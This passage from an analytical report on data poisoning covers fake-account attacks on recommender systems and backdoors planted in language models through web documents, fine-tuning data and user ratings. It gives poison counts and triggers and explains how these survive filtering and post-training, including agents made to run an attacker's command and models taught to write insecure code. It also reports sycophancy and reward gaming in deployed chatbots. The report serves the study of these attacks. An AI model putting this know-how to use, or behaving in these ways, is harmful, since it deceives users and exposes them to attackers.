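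The experiments used six public datasets, including MovieLens, Netflix and Amazon ratings, and varied the number of fake users from 0.5% to 3% of the number of real ones. The paper does not state which budget was used for the main comparison. The campaign ran for up to 18 rounds, took about 24 minutes of computing and used tens of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. With Gemma 2 2B, a model small enough to run on a home computer, the target reached about 2.2% of users, roughly half the 4.2% reached with Claude Opus 4.5.

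### One account as a backdoor trigger

*Single-Node Trigger Backdoor Attacks in Graph-Based Recommendation Systems*, a 2025 conference paper by Li, Jin and colleagues, uses the smallest budget. The trigger is one fake user linked to 20 target items. On four datasets of 21,000 to 53,000 users each, at least 99% of the targeted users had one or more of these items in their top ten recommendations once the trigger was in place. On average, the target items took up seven to nine of the ten places.

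An ordinary user could open one account and click on 20 items, but could not plant the backdoor. Li and colleagues train the recommender and the trigger together to minimise

*L* = α*L*_trigger + β*L*_limit + γ*L*_rec

*L*_rec measures errors in ordinary recommendations. *L*_trigger is low when the trigger brings the target items close to the targeted users, and *L*_limit keeps these items in their normal position when the trigger is absent. The weights α, β and γ set how much each part counts. A platform's own training would include only something like *L*_rec, and someone with a user account cannot add the other two. The attacker also sets the fake user's features directly. The budget of one account therefore covers only activation, and the attack as a whole requires control of training.

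### How much exposure the attacks gained

The next table covers one recommender from each study. If each user's list has *K* places and the site has *N* items, an average item appears in *K*/*N* of the lists. The "average item" column gives this share for comparison. A dash marks a figure that the study does not report or that would not be comparable.

| Study | Data | Fake accounts | Ratings or clicks per account | List | Average item | Target before | Target after |
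|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Du | MovieLens-100K | 50 (5.3%) | At most 36 | Top 5 | 0.3% | 0% | 61%, best of five targets |
| Gu and colleagues | Amazon books | 172 (5%) | Varies by invented person | Top 10 | 0.3% | – | 19% |
| Qiao and colleagues | MovieLens-100K | 9 (1%) | About 59, the average for real users | Top 50 | 3.5% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | MovieLens-100K | 5 to 28 (0.5% to 3%) | – | Top 10 | 0.6% | 0.2% | 4.0% |
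| Li and colleagues | Yelp | 1, plus control of training | 20 | Top 10 | – | – | 100%, any of 20 targets |

The table does not rank the attacks, because the list lengths and targets differ. It does show that an item can remain obscure even after a large relative gain in exposure. Qiao and colleagues' attack more than tripled the exposure of unpopular films in this test, but they still appeared less often than an average film. On MovieLens-1M, a bigger set of film ratings, the attack's largest improvement over the next best attack was 113%. The targets reached 0.83% of top-50 lists, compared with 0.39% for the next best attack.

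The comparison with an average item also weakens one of Gu and colleagues' results. On recommenders that use reviews as well as ratings, the car products they promoted appeared in 0.31% to 0.32% of top-ten lists after the attack. With 3,090 items, an average item appears in 0.32% of lists. The attack may have helped products that started below average, but it did not make them prominent.

### Detection

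Most of the detectors in these experiments look for accounts with unusual ratings or for groups of accounts that behave alike. Wang and Du found that one standard detector caught about 18% of their fake users. They also used an outlier detector, which scores how unusual each account is. Fake accounts scored higher than genuine ones in only about 26% of comparisons, whereas random guessing would give 50%.

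The fake users were therefore more typical than the real ones, which could make them detectable. Qiao and colleagues found the same pattern on MovieLens-100K. Their nine fake accounts were closer to the typical user than real accounts were, and the distances varied only about a twelfth as much. Since a fair number of real users are unusual, an operator could look for groups with too few unusual users, although the attacker could then make some of the fake users more unusual.

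An attack that evades one set of detectors may not evade another. Gu and colleagues reported that two detectors did worse on their language-model profiles than on any of the older designs. Nguyen and colleagues later tested five detectors on AgentSA, a similar attack that Gu's group published in 2026. The detectors' F1 scores were 0.82 to 0.93, where F1 combines the share of fake profiles found with the share of flagged profiles that are fake, and 1 is perfect. On Nguyen and colleagues' own coordinated attack, the scores were only 0.29 to 0.35.

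Those low scores should be interpreted with care. On MovieLens-100K, one detector had an accuracy of 38.5%. It caught 34.5% of the fake accounts, and 36% of the accounts it flagged were fake. These figures are consistent only if about half of the tested accounts were fake, far more than the 0.5% to 3% in the attack. Random guessing would have been right about 50% of the time, and reversing the detector's answers would have raised its accuracy to 61.5%.

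### How realistic the experiments are

MovieLens-100K, which three of the five studies use, dates from the late 1990s and has fewer than 1,000 users. A budget of 1% or 5% sounds modest, but it can overwhelm the real ratings of an item that has only a dozen. Many products in a live shop also have only a dozen ratings, even though the shop has many more users. This is the best reply to the complaint that the datasets are small, since an attacker has no need to promote a bestseller. Gu and colleagues found that their attack worked much better on the least popular fifth of items, and that people with few ratings of their own were easier to influence. They had also removed items with fewer than five ratings, which are probably the easiest targets.

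Timing is a more serious gap. Gu and colleagues divided the ratings at random into training and test sets, added all the fake profiles at once and trained the recommender. On a live site, fake ratings arrive over days or weeks, and a sudden run of five-star reviews may attract attention. Real customers who buy the promoted product also add honest ratings, which push it back down if they dislike it and help the attacker if they like it.

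Nguyen and colleagues' coordinator depends on feedback between rounds. If a platform updated its recommender once a week, 18 rounds would take more than four months, and all the accounts would have to remain open throughout.

None of the detectors in these studies uses an account's age, device or payment details, because the public datasets do not contain them. A platform can use such data to detect a fake profile with ordinary ratings, for example when its account is one of 50 opened on the same phone. The low detection rates therefore apply only to detection from ratings, reviews and links.

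As in the graph studies, attackers described as black-box differ widely in how much they know. Gu and colleagues' attacker needs only product descriptions and the items the site displays. Nguyen and colleagues' procedure starts from the full table of honest ratings, and against graph-based recommenders it uses the choices of real users who rated the target. Qiao and colleagues justify their 25% sample by pointing to public logs and old snapshots. Someone who scrapes a site with public reviews might collect that much, but viewing histories and clicks are usually private.

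An attacker may not know which model a site uses, so researchers test whether the poison also works on models that the attacker did not train. Qiao and colleagues' fake profiles increased the exposure of unpopular items on all five recommenders they tried, and Nguyen and colleagues' did so on ten, each trained from scratch on the poisoned data. These simulated tests support the claim that an attacker need not know the exact model, but every recommender in them learned from the same kind of data as the attacker used. A few researchers have also tried attacks on real shopping and video sites.

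When that changes, the attack can fail completely. Wang and Du removed age, gender and occupation from their fake users and added the ratings to recommenders that use only ratings, and the attack had no useful effect. They also compared two versions of one neural network on a sample of MovieLens-1M. The target reached 41% of top-five lists in the version where personal details and ratings had to pass through the same layers, but 0.3% in the version where personal details could also affect the prediction directly. A commercial platform may use many signals that an outsider cannot see, so the attacker would not know which of these cases applies.

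Without that knowledge, an ordinary user might do almost as well with random profiles. On MovieLens-100K, Qiao and colleagues found that random profiles raised the target's exposure on one recommender from 0.6% to 1.8%, while the diffusion model's profiles raised it to 2.1%. The diffusion model's advantage was much larger on sparser data from the Chinese review site Douban, where, on another recommender, random profiles put the target in 0.03% of lists and the diffusion model's profiles put it in 1.8%.

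## Experiments on language models: documents planted on the public web

Language models learn mainly from text rather than ratings or clicks. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a developer adjusts the model's weights to better predict the next token in billions or trillions of tokens of text. Much of that text comes from the public web, so anyone who publishes a web page may be supplying some of it.

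### From a web page to a chatbot

A planted page has to get through several steps before it can affect a chatbot:

1. Someone publishes it on their own site or on one that accepts contributions, such as Reddit or Wikipedia.
2. A crawler, a program that downloads web pages in bulk, collects it.
3. The developer filters out documents that look low-quality or toxic, and removes duplicates.
4. The developer mixes the remaining text with other sources and pretrains the model on it.
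5. In post-training, the developer turns the pretrained model into a chatbot or an agent, using much smaller and more carefully checked datasets.

An ordinary user controls only the first step. Most of the experiments below start at the fourth step, with researchers adding poisoned documents at random positions in a training set. These experiments measure how the poison affects a model trained on it, but not whether a planted page would end up in the training data.

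A backdoor planted on the web has to survive post-training to affect most users, because few people use a model straight after pretraining. Post-training usually includes supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers, and preference training, which trains it to favour the better of two answers.

### Budgets stated as percentages

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, pretrained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. Their main budget was 0.1%, or 100 million tokens. They tested four attacks separately, then post-trained every model on clean data to see which attacks survived:

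- In the denial-of-service attack, a trigger makes the model produce gibberish. After post-training, it did so for up to 100% of prompts with the trigger. Without the trigger, it produced no more gibberish than a clean model.
- In the context extraction attack, a trigger makes the model repeat its input, which may include a company's private instructions. In models with more than a billion parameters, this revealed more of the input than a handwritten request did on clean models.
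- In the jailbreaking attack, a trigger is meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. This did not survive post-training, although the trigger often made the model's answers incoherent.
- Belief manipulation uses no trigger. The poison favours one product over another, or a false statement over a true one, and the models remained biased towards the attacker's choice.

The belief result is weaker than it may sound, because Zhang and colleagues counted a success when the model gave the attacker's preferred statement a higher probability than the alternative. A model can meet that criterion without ever outputting the statement to a user unprompted.

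The gibberish attack worked about as well at a poison rate of 0.01% as at 0.1%, and it still clearly survived post-training at 0.001%, or one million tokens.

A *Nature Medicine* study by Alber and colleagues at NYU Langone (2025) used the same rate for medical misinformation. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* gives the budget as one million of 100 billion tokens, or 2,000 vaccine articles that cost $5 to generate. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful completions rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. The team also built a defence that checks a model's answers against a database of medical facts. It caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful.

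Both of these 0.001% results come from training sets of 100 billion tokens, so they cannot show whether the share of poisoned text or the number of poisoned articles mattered. In a training set of 10 trillion tokens, 0.001% would be 200,000 articles of the length that Alber and colleagues used, but if only the number matters, 2,000 would still be enough.

### 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) designed the experiments in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* to separate the two. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most from a fixed amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double that amount of text, making eight combinations of model and training set. They added 100, 250 or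 500 poisoned documents to each combination and trained every version with three random seeds, producing 72 models.

The planted behaviour was again to output gibberish. Each poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. To test the attack, Souly and colleagues added the trigger to 300 new prompts and calculated the perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is) of the model's output. They considered a perplexity increase of more than 50 a noticeable breakdown.

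With 250 or 500 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The required number therefore lies somewhere between 100 and 250 for this trigger and behaviour, while the rate varies widely:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
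| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to about 420,000 tokens. The largest model was trained on the same poison as the smallest, mixed into more than 20 times as much clean text, and it learned the backdoor at about the same point in its training. Halving or doubling the clean text for a model of fixed size also made little difference.

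One likely reason is that no clean document contradicts the poison, as in the earlier counting model. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution. Their experiments do not show how much each factor contributes.

The 250-document result has an important limit. Souly and colleagues measured it in models straight after pretraining, before anyone had turned them into chatbots.

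### Language switching and fine-tuning

Gibberish is an easy goal because any disordered output will do. Souly and colleagues therefore tried a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German when the trigger appears. To save computing, they resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its original run. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5% and found that success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on.

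The attack needed more poisoned examples in total when each poisoned batch contained more of them. The model updates its weights after each batch, and Souly and colleagues suggest that it needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned examples to learn the backdoor. In one test with batches made up entirely of poison, the attack's success rate was high after four batches, or about 4,100 poisoned examples at 1,024 per batch. Poison from the web would normally be scattered across batches, which by this reasoning would help the attacker.

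They then tested fine-tuning, which uses much smaller datasets. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests, except when a trigger followed the request. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

They obtained a similar result with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to switch to German. The success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

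The number of poisoned examples needed changed with other settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. With 1,000 examples in total, lowering the learning rate to a sixteenth of its highest setting raised the number needed from 20 to 90. An outsider does not know a developer's learning rate, so they cannot look up the right number in a study.

An ordinary user also has little chance of adding documents to a fine-tuning set. Souly and colleagues suggest that an attacker might be one of the contractors who write the examples, but that requires more than a user account. Some chatbots learn from users' ratings, but rating responses doesn't let users add documents. For someone who publishes on the web, the fine-tuning results are mainly further evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data.

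### Whether clean training removes the backdoor

Souly and colleagues continued to pretrain the poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more updates, and the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened. The rate depended on how the poison had been spread, but they tried only three arrangements and drew no general rule.

Clean fine-tuning could do more to weaken the attack. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, the attack's success rate fell to nearly zero after 100,000 clean examples.

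They also simulated the part of post-training that teaches a chatbot to behave well. German output stood in for bad behaviour, so they trained the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. Training on 100 such examples cut the success rate to below 30% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 examples cut it almost to zero for Pythia.

This test probably overstates how well a developer can defend against a backdoor, because the clean examples discouraged exactly the behaviour that the attacker had planted. A developer who does not know about a backdoor cannot choose examples to counter it. Ordinary safety training does discourage harmful answers, but few developers train a model specifically not to produce random characters. This may be why the jailbreaking attack by Zhang and colleagues failed while the gibberish attack survived.

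Souly and colleagues say they have not demonstrated an attack that survives realistic post-training, but later work sometimes credits them with one. For example, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites both their study and Zhang and colleagues' as showing that planted behaviour survives fine-tuning and preference training, although only Zhang and colleagues showed this.

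### A planted action in an agent

Hu and colleagues did test survival themselves, using a more dangerous behaviour. They built agents that answer a request with a command for the user's computer to run. The backdoor makes the agent issue a command the attacker chose.

They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then put each model through clean supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The attacker in their threat model can add text to the pretraining data but knows nothing about the model or its later training.

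The study compares two kinds of trigger. One is a rare string of characters, which the attacker has to place somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The other is an everyday type of file path that could appear in a user's own request, so the attacker does not have to act a second time.

Hu and colleagues had the agent respond 32 times to each of about 1,000 test prompts per trigger and recorded whether it issued the attacker's command at least once. The table gives the share of prompts for which it did so after all post-training, along with the success rate for a single try. Both figures are averages over three training runs.

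| Parameters | Everyday trigger, at least one of 32 tries | Everyday trigger, single try | Rare string, at least one of 32 tries | Rare string, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The 32-try figure is relevant to an attacker who expects many users to meet the trigger and needs only one success, while the single-try figure is more relevant to an attacker who gets one chance at one person. The rare string's successes came from a minority of prompts. If every try had an independent 1.8% chance, about 44% of prompts would have produced the command at least once in 32 tries, but only 10.5% did.

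The poisoned agents almost never issued the command on ordinary prompts without a trigger, and they performed as well as clean agents on normal tasks.

Post-training made the everyday trigger more effective in the largest model. The 32-try success rate averaged 30% after pretraining, rose to 92% after supervised fine-tuning and stayed there. Hu and colleagues explain that the pretrained model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests, so training it to act as an agent also made the backdoor work more often.

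Poisoned documents that stated the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose were far more effective than sample conversations that demonstrated it. With the everyday trigger and the largest model, the 32-try success rate was 92.7% for the prose documents and 3.2% for the conversations.

Part of the gap between the two triggers may come from the test prompts. The everyday trigger appeared in requests to set something up, where a command like the attacker's would be less out of place. The rare string appeared next to unrelated tasks, and Hu and colleagues excluded requests to download or install anything. Clean models never issued the command on either set of prompts, so the poison caused the models to issue it. But the experiment does not show how the two triggers would compare on the same task.

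### Half a million documents

Hu and colleagues used far more documents than Souly and colleagues did. By their count, poisoning 0.01% of the same 100 billion tokens takes 50,000 documents, so their main experiments, at 0.1%, used about 500,000 documents averaging 200 tokens each.

Smaller budgets were tested with the rare string and the largest model, in one training run each. In the run with 500,000 documents, the 32-try success rate was 20.0%, the highest of the three runs behind the 10.5% average. The rate fell to 0.8% with 50,000 documents and was 1.4% with 2,500.

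The 1.4% corresponds to about 14 of 1,000 prompts, and a success rate of 0.07% per try. The same tasks without the trigger produced no successes, so a faint backdoor seems to have survived. The rate rose from 0.8% to 1.4% with a twentieth of the poison, probably by chance.

Five further runs used 250 documents, with various combinations of model size and trigger. After post-training, none of them produced the attacker's command even once. Hu and colleagues also trained a model of each size with 50,000 documents and the rare string, which gave a direct comparison of count and rate:

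| Parameters | Training tokens | Poison rate | Success in at least one of 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

Neither the count nor the rate explains these results, because the count was the same in all three runs and the middle rate did best by far. The 1.7-billion-parameter model also did better here than the 4.0% it averaged with ten times as many documents in a larger training set. These are single runs, and repeated runs in the main experiments differed by a factor of five or more, so the results don't establish a trend.

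### Why the required number varies

The next table compares the budgets. The rows for Zhang and colleagues and Hu and colleagues describe models after post-training, and the row for Souly and colleagues describes models before it. A dash marks an unreported figure.

| Study | Planted behaviour | Documents | Poisoned tokens | Poison rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | – | 1 million | 0.001% | Clear effect |
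| Alber and colleagues | Medical misinformation, no trigger | 2,000 | 1 million | 0.001% | 4.8% more harmful completions |
| Souly and colleagues, largest model | Gibberish after a trigger | 250 | 420,000 | 0.00016% | Clear effect |
| Hu and colleagues, largest model | Attacker's command after a rare string | 2,500 | 500,000 | 0.0005% | 1.4% in 32 tries, one run |
| Hu and colleagues, largest model | Attacker's command after a rare string | 500,000 | 100 million | 0.1% | 10.5% in 32 tries |
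| Hu and colleagues, largest model | Attacker's command after an everyday trigger | 500,000 | 100 million | 0.1% | 92.7% in 32 tries |

Document length explains some of the apparent gap between 250 and 2,500 documents. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents were each about eight times as long as Hu and colleagues' 2,500, so the two sets contain similar amounts of text. The 250 documents that failed in Hu and colleagues' experiments contained only about 50,000 tokens. An attacker who pays per document would prefer a few long ones, but neither study tested whether a long document affects a model more than a short one.

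The behaviour probably matters more. To produce gibberish, a model only has to stop making sense, whereas the agent has to reproduce a particular command in a format that did not appear with the trigger during pretraining. The trigger also matters, subject to the earlier reservation about test prompts. Later training removed the language-switching backdoor, left the gibberish one intact, and brought out the agent's, which had hardly been visible before.

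No two of these studies differ in only one respect, so comparing them cannot show how much each factor contributes. A useful next experiment would put Souly and colleagues' models through Hu and colleagues' post-training and count how many gibberish documents the backdoor then needs. The closest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose gibberish attack survived post-training. It used one million tokens of poison, only about two and a half times as much text as 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents. However, the poison in Zhang and colleagues' attack imitated chats, which may have helped it carry over to a chatbot.

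An attack on a real model would probably need more than 250 documents, since that figure is for an easy behaviour. There is better evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, which held for two behaviours in pretraining and two in fine-tuning. But most of that evidence comes from one study, and Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini co-wrote all three pretraining papers, so results from an unconnected group would add more than another experiment by the same people.

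### Frontier models

The largest model in these experiments had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. If a developer trained on 10 trillion tokens, 250 documents of the same length would make up 0.0000042% of the training text, nearly 40 times less than the lowest rate at which Souly and colleagues saw the attack succeed. Their results suggest that the number of documents needed would stay about the same, but this is an extrapolation.

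Developers also often train a model on far more text than the 20 tokens per parameter that Souly and colleagues used as their standard. Zhang and colleagues used 100 billion tokens, which they describe as 5% of the full training run for OLMo, the open model they copied. The full run would therefore be about 2 trillion tokens, or nearly 300 per parameter for the 7-billion-parameter version. Souly and colleagues trained on at most about 40 tokens per parameter. Many developers now add a stage of training on high-quality text between pretraining and post-training, and Hu and colleagues say that its effect on poison is unknown.

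In Hu and colleagues' main experiments, larger models were more vulnerable to the same amount of poison. Zhang and colleagues saw this only for context extraction and found no clear pattern for their other attacks. Neither result is enough to predict what would happen in a model a hundred times larger.

Zhang and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several poison rates, and check which ones remain at the end. This test would include the developer's real post-training, which outside researchers can only imitate.

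### Filters and duplicates

In all three pretraining studies, the researchers inserted the poison themselves, so it did not have to pass a developer's filters. The behaviour that needs the fewest poisoned documents may also be the one whose documents are easiest to filter, because a page with hundreds of random tokens has very high perplexity and some filters discard such pages. The prose that worked best for Hu and colleagues has no such obvious signs.

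Zhang and colleagues argue that their context extraction and belief documents would pass most filters because they are in normal English. They also note that filters may not apply everywhere; the developers of OLMo, for example, did not check Wikipedia articles for toxicity. These arguments are reasonable, but they do not measure how much poison a filter would let through.

A partial filter would make the attack harder without ruling it out. Searching the training data for the trigger may also miss the attack. Hu and colleagues cite a method by Bouaziz and colleagues in which the trigger never appears in the training text. But that method uses a model's gradients to design the poison, which is beyond most people who can publish a web page.

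Deduplication could weaken some attacks more than others. Souly and colleagues' documents each had different random text, so software that looks for exact copies would keep them. The belief manipulation attack was more repetitive. It divided 100 million tokens among 100 comparisons, or about a million tokens each if the shares were equal, but had only 40 training questions per comparison, so each question must have appeared many times. Removing most of these near-copies might make the attack much weaker, and varying the text would take the attacker more work.

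### Documents that may never arrive

An attacker who publishes on the web does not know which pages a developer will collect or when. Hu and colleagues cite follow-up work showing that planted content can enter realistic web-crawl pipelines, but the attacker still has to guess how much of it will get through. If each page had a 10% chance of reaching the training set, an attacker who planted 2,500 pages would get 250 into it on average, and fewer than that about half the time.

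Pages on the same site are also likely to be included or excluded together. If the crawler skips the site or a filter blocks it, all 2,500 could be missing from the training data. Spreading them over many sites reduces this risk but requires more accounts or domains.

Writing the pages is easier than the rest of the attack. Futurism reports that Alber and colleagues generated 150,000 medical articles within 24 hours. At about 500 tokens each, the articles would total 75 million tokens, or three-quarters of the text in Hu and colleagues' largest budget.

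The attacker may not learn for months whether the attack worked. Once the developer releases a model, anyone with access can test it by typing in the trigger. If the trigger has no effect, the attacker cannot tell whether the crawler missed the pages, a filter removed them, there were too few of them, or post-training erased the backdoor.

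## Experiments on language models: ratings given by users

A user may be able to influence a chatbot by rating its answers, even if none of their web pages reach a training set. Many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and some providers use the ratings in preference training. Because the model writes the answers, a user who wants it to recommend a certain product has to get it to write a recommendation and then give that answer a thumbs-up.

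### How a rating changes a model

Some providers train a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer. They then use reinforcement learning to make the chatbot produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Others train the chatbot directly on the rated answers. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) does this with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each answer, while Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) needs a better and a worse answer to the same prompt.

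KTO and DPO both compare the chatbot with a copy saved before this training began. For each answer, they calculate

*r* = log(new probability / old probability)

If training doubles an answer's probability, *r* is about 0.69, and if training halves it, *r* is about −0.69. KTO raises *r* for answers with a thumbs-up and lowers it for answers with a thumbs-down. DPO raises the better answer's *r* relative to the worse one's.

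### Ratings in deployed chatbots

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing the rollout. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this probably increased the sycophancy.

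The episode shows that users' ratings can be used to train a deployed model, but it was not an attack. The rating signal was only one of several changes that OpenAI thought might have contributed. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so the ratings presumably reflected the tastes of a very large group. The episode does not show whether a few people could have a similar effect.

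OpenAI's checks before release are more relevant to an attacker. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. If these checks could miss a change in the model's general manner, they could probably also miss a false claim about one obscure topic.

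Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model trained on the heart reactions that users of the Meta AI chatbot can give to an answer. In a live test, the version that gave most weight to this signal received 28% more hearts. The share of its answers containing "bye" also rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so answers containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to receive one, and the model learned the habit without any user deliberately teaching it.

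### Planting a claim with ratings

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether an ordinary user could plant specific content in a model. The attacker prompts the model so that it sometimes gives a false version of an answer, then rates the false version up and the true one down.

The false version must be neither too rare nor too common in the model's answers, because an attacker can't reward an answer the model never gives or make one more likely if the model always gives it. In a simplified model with two possible answers, the expected effect of each request is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of the false answer. The effect is greatest when *p* is 50% and about 25 times smaller when *p* is 1%. In practice, GPT-5 gave the answer the attacker wanted 43% of the time, and the 7-billion-parameter open models Qwen 2.5 and Zephyr gave it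 47% and 68% of the time.

For the main experiments, Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr with KTO on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them poisoned. They generated the poisoned ratings with a script and took the honest ones from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They then tested the model on multiple-choice and open-ended questions, without the attacker's special requests. A dash marks a figure missing from the main text.

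| Planted behaviour | Multiple choice before | Multiple choice after | Open-ended answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim about an invented animal | 5% | 51% or 65% | Generally absent |
| False financial news | 34% | 80.7% | Generally absent |
| Insecure code | – | 53% | 60% |

The 65% comes from a version of the attack in which each request also contained the question that the attacker wanted the model to answer falsely, and the 51% from a version without that question. A model picking at random between two statements would choose the false one half the time, so 51% may mean only that the model no longer favored the true statement. The 65% and the 80.7% are better evidence that it had come to favor the false one.

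Adding honest ratings did little to weaken the attack. With 100 poisoned ratings and 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned ratings matters more than their share of all ratings, as Souly and colleagues found for planted documents.

However, the honest ratings came from a general dataset and probably had little to do with the events in question. On a live service, many people would ask about the stock market and approve of accurate answers. Few would ask about an invented animal, so it is an easier target, but few attackers would care about it.

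The attack had little effect on general ability. Scores on a short test of academic knowledge stayed at around 60% after the animal attack.

### Weaker results in open-ended answers

People who use a chatbot rarely ask it to choose between two prepared statements. When Hillel and colleagues asked open-ended questions about the animal or the financial news, the model generally answered as it would have before the attack. They tried training sets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 ratings, with 10%, 30% or 40% poisoned, and even 2,000 poisoned ratings out of 5,000 were not enough to change this.

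In a preliminary experiment with 10,000 ratings, half of them poisoned, false content appeared in 16% of open-ended answers. An attacker would have to supply 5,000 ratings, as many as all other users combined, which is far more than an ordinary user could supply on a large service.

The insecure code was much easier to plant than the false facts. When 200 of the 2,000 ratings were poisoned, the model skipped a check on a server's identity in 60% of its open-ended solutions, which could expose the data of anyone using the code to interception. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows than to teach it a new fact. Skipping the check is also a small change to otherwise ordinary code, whereas the false facts require a different answer.

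They also tested an attacker with access to the training data, who could pair the plain question directly with the false answer. With the same 200 examples out of 2,000, the model chose the false answer in 97% of multiple-choice tests and gave it in 93% of open-ended ones. So preference training can teach a model new facts. The limits on an ordinary user prevented most of this effect in open-ended answers, but much less of it in multiple-choice tests.

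The attack was much weaker with DPO than with KTO. For the invented animal, Hillel and colleagues report 11% in multiple-choice tests and 5% in open-ended answers, again with 200 poisoned examples out of 2,000. They don't make clear whether the 11% is the final rate or the increase. They call the effects comparable to those of KTO, but KTO reached 51% or 65% in the same multiple-choice tests. The DPO result shows that the attack isn't limited to one training method, though it may not work equally well with others.

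One possible reason is that DPO rewards only the gap between two answers. Training can widen this gap by making the true answer less likely, without making the false one much more likely. DPO also needs pairs of answers, so a thumbs-up on a single answer can be used only if the provider pairs that answer with another.

### Attacks through a reward model

Hillel and colleagues trained the chatbot directly on the rated answers. If the ratings are used to train a reward model instead, the reward model must learn to prefer the false answer, and the chatbot must then produce that answer during reinforcement learning, when the attacker no longer writes the requests. Han and colleagues had their chatbot generate four answers to each prompt and trained it on the one selected. If a chatbot gives a false answer to a plain question once in 1,000 tries, that answer will appear among four answers only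 about 0.4% of the time, so even a badly corrupted reward model could rarely reward it.

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) found that the second step was much harder than the first. The attacker in the paper is an annotator who writes prompts and chooses the better of two answers. The annotator adds a trigger to harmful requests and chooses the more harmful answer, hoping that the trigger will later make the chatbot comply with any such request.

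Poisoning 212 comparisons, or 0.5% of the data, reduced a 7-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy at recognising the safer answer from 73% to 43% when the trigger was present. Its accuracy without the trigger did not fall. But the backdoor appeared in the final chatbot only when about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100, were poisoned. Rando and Tramèr think poisoning that many is probably impractical. A backdoor limited to one harmful topic required poisoning 3%.

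Like a user, this annotator can't write the answers. But the answers come from a model without safety training, which readily produces harmful text that the annotator can approve. A public chatbot would refuse many of the same requests, so an ordinary user would often have no harmful answer to reward.

Rando and Tramèr also suggest that the poison rate matters more than the count, because two passes through data with 3% poison were less effective than one pass with 5%. This is weak evidence, since repeating examples is not the same as adding new ones. They did not vary the size of the clean dataset, so their experiments can't show whether the rate or the count matters more.

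*POISONBENCH* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tests an attacker with more control, who promotes a brand or a politician by rewriting the preferred answers to mention the name and adding a trigger to the prompts. Fu and colleagues poisoned 3% of a preference dataset in this way and tested 22 models. When the trigger was present, the average increase in mentions ranged from less than one percentage point to 82 points across models. Larger models were not consistently safer.

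Another attack added a trigger to 5% of a different dataset and swapped the better and worse answers. With the trigger present, helpfulness scores fell by 21 to 58 points depending on the model, but honesty scores fell by no more than 12.

Fu and colleagues argue that even a tiny amount of poison can substantially change a model. Their own formula does not always support this. For mentions of Tesla by Llama 3 8B, they obtained

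log *f* = 143*r* − 7.4

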